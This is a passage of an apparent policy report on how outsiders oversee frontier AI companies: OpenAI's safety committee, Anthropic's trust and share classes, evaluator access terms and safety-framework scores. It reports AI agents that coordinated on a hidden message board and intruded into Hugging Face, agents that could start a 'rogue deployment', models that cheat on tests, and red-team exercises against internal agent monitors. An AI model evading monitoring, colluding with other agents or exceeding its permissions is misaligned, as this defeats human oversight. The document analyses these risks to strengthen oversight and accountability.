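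Public evidence therefore shows that the committee delayed models at least twice before mid-May 2026, but does not show that it stopped or delayed any during 2026. It may have done so privately. Managers who expect the committee to refuse a model might withdraw it first, and outsiders would see only a decision by the company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. If the committee was involved, OpenAI could have partly answered this objection by saying so.

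It is also doubtful whether the committee can investigate for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, however, and the committee may have unannounced help. OpenAI could easily clear this up by publishing how many people work for the committee.

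Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on risk assessments by company employees. OpenAI has split up the central team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The change may help engineers act on warnings sooner, but it also means the committee gets more of its evidence from people whose main job is to finish the product.

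### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has five trustees, and Anthropic designed it so that they would have no financial interest in the company (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which originally let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four, but the pseudonymous analyst loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario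 Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors would have lost a vote split along those lines, so overseers can weaken their own control by being slow to fill a seat.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, even with all its seats filled. Its published powers also don't include a right to stop a release. If the trustees believe a new model needs three more months of testing, they can advise management to wait and try to persuade the directors they elected. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them and hope the new ones vote differently. But directors owe their duties to the company, so the new ones would not have to follow the trustees' wishes either.

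Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded after reading Anthropic's filing that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz). Anthropic similarly describes the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the company on benefits and risks. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust, its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, praised his background in law, governance and international affairs in a statement published by Anthropic. Such experience is useful for choosing directors, but less so for deciding whether a company has tested a model properly.

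The trust depends heavily on management for information. In 2023 Anthropic said it would give the trust advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In its 2024 safety framework, the company also promised to show the board and the trust its assessment of a model's capabilities before going ahead with certain decisions. In both cases the trustees see what managers have prepared, and there is little public sign that the trust has technical staff who could check that information.

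Outsiders can see whom the trust elects but not why. According to loops, the trust does not have to make any public filings, and its governing agreement is not public.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports. Its registration statement set out five classes of shares (Anthropic):

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Any share of profits? |
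|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing | Yes |

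Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The extra votes protect them from impatient investors. That could matter soon, because Anthropic is likely to spend billions of dollars in its first years as a public company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The founders could keep a cautious director they had elected even if every other shareholder voted to remove that person.

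However, the founders have a financial interest that the trustees lack. The Class F share pays nothing, but each founder also held more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth weakens the personal motive but does not remove their interest in the company's success.

The listing may also have weakened the trust's majority on the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect three more, with the founders holding a majority of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' reports, so this account deserves some caution.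 If it is accurate, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own and would probably need the founders' agreement to fill a fourth.

Stock exchange rules normally require an independent nominating committee. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The trust's power over the board therefore let a founder join the committee that can reportedly reject one of the trust's nominees.

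The listing helps oversight in some ways. A listed American company must promptly report changes to its board, so investors and the press will learn whom the trust has elected or removed. The trust also elected both members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

The trust may also become stronger over time. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outside investor could not replace all the elected directors in one year.

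### Who can change the trust

Under the certificate in force in October 2026, Anthropic needed the consent of the trust and of a supermajority (a majority well above half) of several other share classes to turn Class T into ordinary shares. But a separate agreement governs the trust itself. In Anthropic's original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

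Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' votes could be decisive. Suppose that changing the trust required 75 per cent of all votes, including those from the founders' special share. The founders would have 50.1 per cent and would need another 24.9, about half of everyone else's votes. All the other shareholders together would have only 49.9 per cent. This threshold is invented, and the real rule may count votes by class. But under any rule of this kind, outside investors could not change the trust without the founders, while the founders could change it with enough support from other shareholders.

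This matters because nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board in November 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, Dario Amodei's co-founders and employees could overrule an attempt by Anthropic's trustees to force him out.

### Arguments over legal control

The main argument for these structures is that a legal right remains in force even when it becomes inconvenient for the company. OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit in 2024 but had to accept a more limited change, because two attorneys general could enforce the nonprofit's charitable mission. OpenAI had written that mission into its founding documents nine years earlier, when it had no product to sell. Google's advisory council gave nobody outside the company a comparable right to enforce.

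Legal control can also help managers who want to be careful. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. An investor who bought shares after reading this has less reason to complain if the company does so.

Critics doubt that the rights mean much in practice. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is some evidence against his claim. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what those delays cost, and Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by Head Topics, argues that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly.

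Investors also have influence that does not depend on votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against about $131 billion in hand before the share sale. A company in this position must keep its customers and lenders confident, whoever elects its directors. It could afford to delay one model by two months, but if a trust blocked every major product for a year, the company might be unable to pay its bills. This is a reason for overseers to act early and in small steps, and a reason to ask whether a company could still afford to stop before it signs such commitments.

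As defenders of amendment clauses point out, somebody must be able to remove trustees who do the job badly, but that does not justify giving the power to the founders and staff whom the trust is meant to restrain. A waiting period would help. For example, shareholders could vote to change the trust but have to wait 90 days before the change took effect, while the trustees published their objections. OpenAI's nonprofit already has to warn California's attorney general before it gives up its rights, whereas Anthropic has announced no similar agreement with a public official.

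Companies defend secrecy by arguing that an overseer's decisions may reveal details of unreleased products. This can justify withholding a model's name or the method of an attack, but not how often overseers step in. OpenAI's committee could publish how many releases it delayed each year, for how long, and for what general kind of risk. Kolter revealed some of this in open court without apparent harm to the company. The public heard it only because Musk had sued OpenAI. The jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

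## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees depend on what managers show them. Outside evaluators can run their own tests, which makes them harder to mislead, but the company decides which models, records and people they can reach. The public has to trust the company on any safety claim that an evaluator cannot check.

### Levels of access

Evaluators with the least access have the same access as any customer. They send requests to a released model, usually through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model), and study the answers. This can reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards or about systems that only the company's staff can use.

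With more access, an outside evaluator can test a model before its release, including versions without safeguards. The company may also let her read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it generates to work through a problem before answering. When a model cheats on a test, this text sometimes describes the cheating.

An outside evaluator who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does needs to know how the company trained it. Useful materials include the training data, the tasks that earned the model high scores, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Monitoring records show what AI agents have done inside the company and which alarms they set off. Internal messages and conversations with staff can show how people responded to the alarms.

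| What the evaluator can see | A claim she can check | A claim she must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | The public version refuses to help with weapons | The model could not help even without its safeguards |
| Unreleased versions without safeguards | The model could not help even without its safeguards | Training did not reward the model for deceiving people |
| Training data and checkpoints | Training did not reward the model for deceiving people | Agents have behaved well in internal use |
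| Monitoring records | Agents have behaved well in internal use | Staff acted properly on every alarm |
| Internal messages and staff | Staff acted properly on every alarm | Nobody has hidden or deleted anything |

Companies don't have to grant access in this order, so an evaluator could interview staff without testing a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a common way of describing evaluators' access, note that evaluators often get limited use of the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

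Claims that something has never happened are especially hard to check. Suppose a company says its agents have never tried to evade monitoring, but they do so in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator who reads 500 runs chosen at random has about a 39 per cent chance of finding even one case. She would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. If the company picks the runs, even 3,000 without a case prove very little, because it could have left out the runs that had one.

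*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At higher levels, they get longer and wider access, so they can check more of the company's statements. Level 4 means continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

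A level 1 audit could support the claim that a model gives little help to someone building a biological weapon, because auditors can test that directly. It could do little to support the claim that staff investigate every serious alarm, because checking that requires records and interviews. Only an audit close to level 4 could give outsiders much confidence that a company has no undisclosed dangerous model.

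### From early pilots to the Frontier Risk Report

METR, the nonprofit that later examined the Hugging Face intrusion, grew out of a team called ARC Evals, which tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. The team warned at the time that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's risks without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

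Some people nevertheless described this work as an audit. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which called the projects informal pilots and said that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access from any company. METR had worked under secrecy agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needed.

METR later began reviewing companies' own safety arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its case that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. But the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic answered many of their questions in good faith, and a company determined to mislead them probably could have.

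This kind of review can still be useful. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI might automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the section and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Reviewers can find a weak argument by reading closely, but they can find a false figure that way only if it contradicts something else they have seen.

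METR also began sending people into the companies. One of its researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had done a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Both exercises were narrow enough to produce useful findings in a few weeks.

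In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about how well each company could control its agents, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could hold back their own confidential evidence but could not edit METR's conclusions.

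METR considered what harmful actions agents could take inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it concluded that agents at all four companies could start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would pursue their own goals without permission. This judgement about what agents could do depended on each company's internal defences, so METR could not have made it by testing released products.

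METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol the following month shows how much an evaluator can miss even with fairly good access. METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. It published a summary on 26 June, after OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approved it. By then, OpenAI employees had seen the agents' message board. The materials METR listed did not include monitoring records from OpenAI's own tests, so unless OpenAI mentioned the board in its questionnaire answers, METR had no obvious way to learn of it. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, began less than two weeks later.

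### Six days at OpenAI

After the intrusion, OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI originally gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice.

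The agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages. If each of the three investigators worked eight hours on all six days, they had 144 hours between them. Spending 30 seconds on each message would have taken more than 580 hours, before they looked at the agents' reasoning or their actions on Hugging Face's servers.

They therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' analyses often left out important details, or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. People can check an AI system's summary of a suspicious message against the original, but they can't easily find suspicious messages that the system missed, so the investigation is stronger evidence for what it found than for the absence of anything else suspicious.

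The investigation's scope was also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues themselves give the dates as 26 June to 13 July, which would include the alert that on-call staff misjudged on 27 June. Both periods exclude the first sightings of the message board in late May.

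The subject of the investigation mattered more than the dates it covered. The investigators studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, while OpenAI's report covered the events before and after the attack. The main account of how OpenAI's employees handled the warnings therefore came from the company itself, and outsiders had much better evidence about the agents' conduct than about that of the people in charge of them.

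### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would also let independent evaluators in, with "employee-like access".

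Neither phrase says much about what an evaluator can see, because employees don't all have the same access. A salesperson at OpenAI cannot open the training data, and an engineer who can may not know what the directors have discussed. A company could give an evaluator the same access as one of its employees and still withhold almost everything important.

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter that more than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who carry out similar risk assessments, and "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". The only exceptions to access are for sensitive data belonging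 to customers and other third parties.

According to the letter, evaluators should examine serious incidents and the company's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards, as well as its models. Full access to one model would not meet this standard if the evaluator could see nothing about how managers decide to use it. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which hope to get this kind of access, so they are not neutral, but they know from experience which restrictions make their work difficult.

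### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The company has three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. The third tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

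SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In September they announced plans for a partnership on model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access, so the public can't yet tell how much Faculty will be allowed to see.

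Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can examine incidents and the company's practices as well as its models, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes.

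Evaluators still cannot see customers' data, legally privileged communications, or the architecture of the models (how their parts fit together). Excluding customers' data is consistent with the Evaluator Forum's letter, but excluding architecture is not. Architecture could matter a good deal for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do part of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read, staff who monitor its written chain of thought might miss a plan to misbehave, and an evaluator who didn't know the design might trust the monitoring too much. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. This helps only if someone at the company recognises that it is important.

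Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs has a more basic objection. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and suspects it will have no time to review the things that matter. His concern is reasonable, as the six days at OpenAI showed. But a small team with wide access can choose where to look, and managers cannot be sure which alarm or project it will ask about next.

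A METR study of the pace of Anthropic's research gives some idea of what internal data can add. The study was separate from the work of the six embedded staff and began earlier. METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included test scores for unreleased models, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

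METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders who saw only the released models could not have measured this nearly as well, because a company chooses when to release each model and may hold back its best one. The report's redactions, which McCandlish admitted were extensive, make the estimate harder for others to check.

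Anthropic still decides which outside evaluators can test its models before release. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had worked with Anthropic before, but its earlier access evidently gave it no right to test the next model.

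### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. The evaluators have different tasks and terms.

Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. It will send a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, and will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims:

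1. Training did not encourage models to subvert the company's controls.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
3. They have not tried it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, and records of how staff intervened in training. It will also show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. These materials are well suited to testing the claims. But OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, and it selects the employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones. The claim about internal use is the most vulnerable to these limits, because a gap in the records could hide the behaviour Apollo is looking for.

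Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence, though Apollo can use what the employee said to look for that evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Mowshowitz reports, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how the refusal weakens the conclusions.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can take samples of the run's checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, which is an advantage because it can follow up something strange instead of running a fixed list of tests.

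In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". ITPro reported that METR would run two assessments, but OpenAI has only preliminarily agreed to the second, a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring. The two sides have not settled the scope of that test.

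Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment late in training. Judging these tests is useful because many other decisions rely on them. Transluce will get the tests and their results, selected models, and documents from OpenAI's safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough). It can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones the public already knows least about. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions.

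Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to watch training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI promises them "deep access" to its models and systems but has not said what this includes. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to oversight because Goodfire's main job is to improve OpenAI's work, not to judge it for anyone else.

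OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after announcing the agreements, so these assessments could not have influenced that release.

### Whether the pledges were kept

| | Evaluator Forum's letter | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for the four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable employee | Senior staff doing similar risk assessments | Risk assessment teams | None; each evaluator gets selected resources |
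| Conversations | Direct and private, with relevant staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; others on request |
| What is off limits | Sensitive data of customers and third parties | Customers' data, legally privileged material, architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and internal messages on Slack |
| Company's own conduct | Included | Included | Mostly outside the first assessments |

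Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, but so far with only one evaluator, and the public knows the terms mostly from Anthropic itself. OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but points out that they are short pilots and that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

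Critics object most to the limits on talking with staff. Evaluators can have substantive discussions only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI's management before talking to anyone else, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which retells an NPR report. They also cannot read staff messages on Slack. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argued that interviews help evaluators find out what they are missing. An engineer might tell an evaluator over lunch that a test was badly designed, but she is less likely to if her manager has to arrange the meeting.

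OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, that evaluators may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. Altman promised more than the accord requires, so OpenAI could honour the accord and still break his pledge. Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable if they are a first step towards broader ones.

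The Hugging Face intrusion shows how the difference in access could matter. It grew out of a test of hacking ability, so an evaluator confined to one reinforcement learning run would probably not have foreseen it. Apollo might have found the 27 June alert in the records of flagged behaviour, but it would have needed OpenAI's help to question the on-call staff who decided to let the test continue. An evaluator with METR's terms at Anthropic could have questioned them directly, but would still have had to notice the alert among many others.

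### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies have good reasons to protect some of their information. Customers who put medical or legal documents into a chatbot have not agreed to let outside researchers read them. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, and each additional person with access gives thieves another opportunity to steal them. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

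Trade secrets are more difficult because the same fact may matter to both a rival and a safety researcher. The details of a training method could help a competitor catch up, but they could also explain why a model has learned to hide its mistakes. Anthropic worries about revealing its architecture because evaluators may also work with other developers. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, and now has agreements to work inside two direct rivals.

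METR protects companies' confidential information partly by limiting which of its own staff can see it. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group within METR. The team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material. A company that trusts such arrangements to protect its unreleased models should be able to trust them with much of its other confidential information.

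Security and trade secrets justify keeping model weights on the company's own computers and stopping evaluators from taking copies home. They are a weaker reason to choose which employees evaluators may talk to, since a secrecy agreement binds an evaluator whoever she speaks to. A company could reasonably refuse full access to Slack, because its messages mix safety discussions with customers' problems, legal advice and employees' private affairs. But it could still let evaluators read the channels where staff discuss alarms and test results.

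### Checking claims without revealing secrets

Some technical methods would let an evaluator check a claim without seeing all the information behind it. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The company loads its model, the evaluator loads her test questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed beforehand to share. The evaluator never gets the model's weights, and the company cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one.

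An enclave works best for a fixed set of questions and is less suited to an investigation in which each discovery changes what the evaluator wants to look at next. It also doesn't by itself show that the tested model is the one the company's staff are using.

A digital fingerprint can help an evaluator check whether the model in use is the one she tested. The fingerprint is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The evaluator could record the fingerprint when she tests the model and compare it later with that of the model in use. She would not need to see the weights if she could trust the computer that calculated the fingerprints.

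The same method can protect monitoring records. Suppose a company sends an evaluator the fingerprint of its records every night. The fingerprint discloses nothing about their contents. If an accident happens six weeks later and the company hands over the records, she can recalculate each night's fingerprint and see whether anyone has changed or deleted an entry since. If the company had sent the fingerprint for 27 June that night, nobody could later have deleted the alert without being caught. But the method cannot reveal events that the monitoring system never recorded.

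For Slack messages and other sensitive records, the evaluator could write a search and let the company run it. She might ask for every message from May to July that mentions an agent reaching the internet without permission. Company staff would remove customers' names and legal advice before passing on the results, and would tell her how many messages they had withheld. To discourage them from withholding too much, a lawyer whom both sides trust could read a random sample of the withheld messages. If 10 per cent of the withheld messages should have been released, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those.

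## What companies promise to publish and what they publish

Most people will never see a company's monitoring records or question its engineers, so they depend on what the company publishes. A company that calls itself transparent may still keep some things secret.

### Rules, results and decisions

An AI company can publish the rules it sets for itself, the results of its tests, or its decisions and the reasons for them. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. Its rules forbid releasing any version that deletes users' files without permission in more than one task in 1,000. In tests, a new version does this in four tasks in 1,000. The company releases it anyway because its engineers believe users can always recover the files.

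| What the company publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Whether the limit is strict enough, and whether the company later loosens it | Whether the new version meets it |
| The test result | Whether users lose files about as often as the company found | That the company broke its own rule |
| The rule and the result | That the new version failed | Why the company released it |
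| The rule, the result and the decision with its reasons | Whether users really can recover the files, and whether the company excuses the next failure too | Anything the company left out of all three |

Safety frameworks set out rules, while system cards contain mostly results. OpenAI added another set of rules in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use frameworks and system cards unevenly, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

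OpenAI explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to press accounts, its explanation only described the model's faults. To judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard, a reader would also need to know how frequent such faults must be before OpenAI withholds a model.

### What makes a promise testable

Outsiders can check a promise if it names an act, a trigger, a deadline and someone who can see whether the company kept it. Few promises in safety frameworks name all four. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Naver, a South Korean internet company, sets itself an unusually clear schedule of evaluating its models every three months or when their performance increases sixfold. That covers the act, the trigger and the deadline, but outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation took place unless Naver publishes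 something each time.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework shows what a vague promise looks like. It states that the company's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company can't break this promise, because "may" allows it to do nothing and its own staff decide what is necessary. A testable version might read:

> If monitoring shows that a released model has got past a safeguard described in its safety case, Google DeepMind will revise the safety case within 30 days and publish a summary of the change. An outside evaluator with access to the monitoring records will report each year on whether the company missed any revisions.

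The new wording requires the company to make a revision but lets it decide what the revision contains. The evaluator is there because readers can't know about an incident that the company never mentions.

Companies have also made testable promises vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
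| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Neither company clearly justified these changes. They may have found that the earlier wording did not work, or they may do more in private than they now promise in public. Unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved its policy based on experience or dropped a commitment.

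### How twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, first published their study in December 2025. They assessed the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises responsibility for them. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the last, and two more then checked all the scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

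Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The largest gap was in how companies organise responsibility. The median score was 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best practices would score 75 per cent. Banks and nuclear operators worked out most of these practices long ago, so AI companies can't easily blame the gap on immature science.

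Independent oversight inside companies was especially weak. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for its framework, and it was unclear whether this person makes decisions or challenges them. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic was the only company with a clearly described overseer outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

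Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit, in which staff check whether processes run by their colleagues work. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it promised an independent internal audit but did not make clear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only compliance with procedure.

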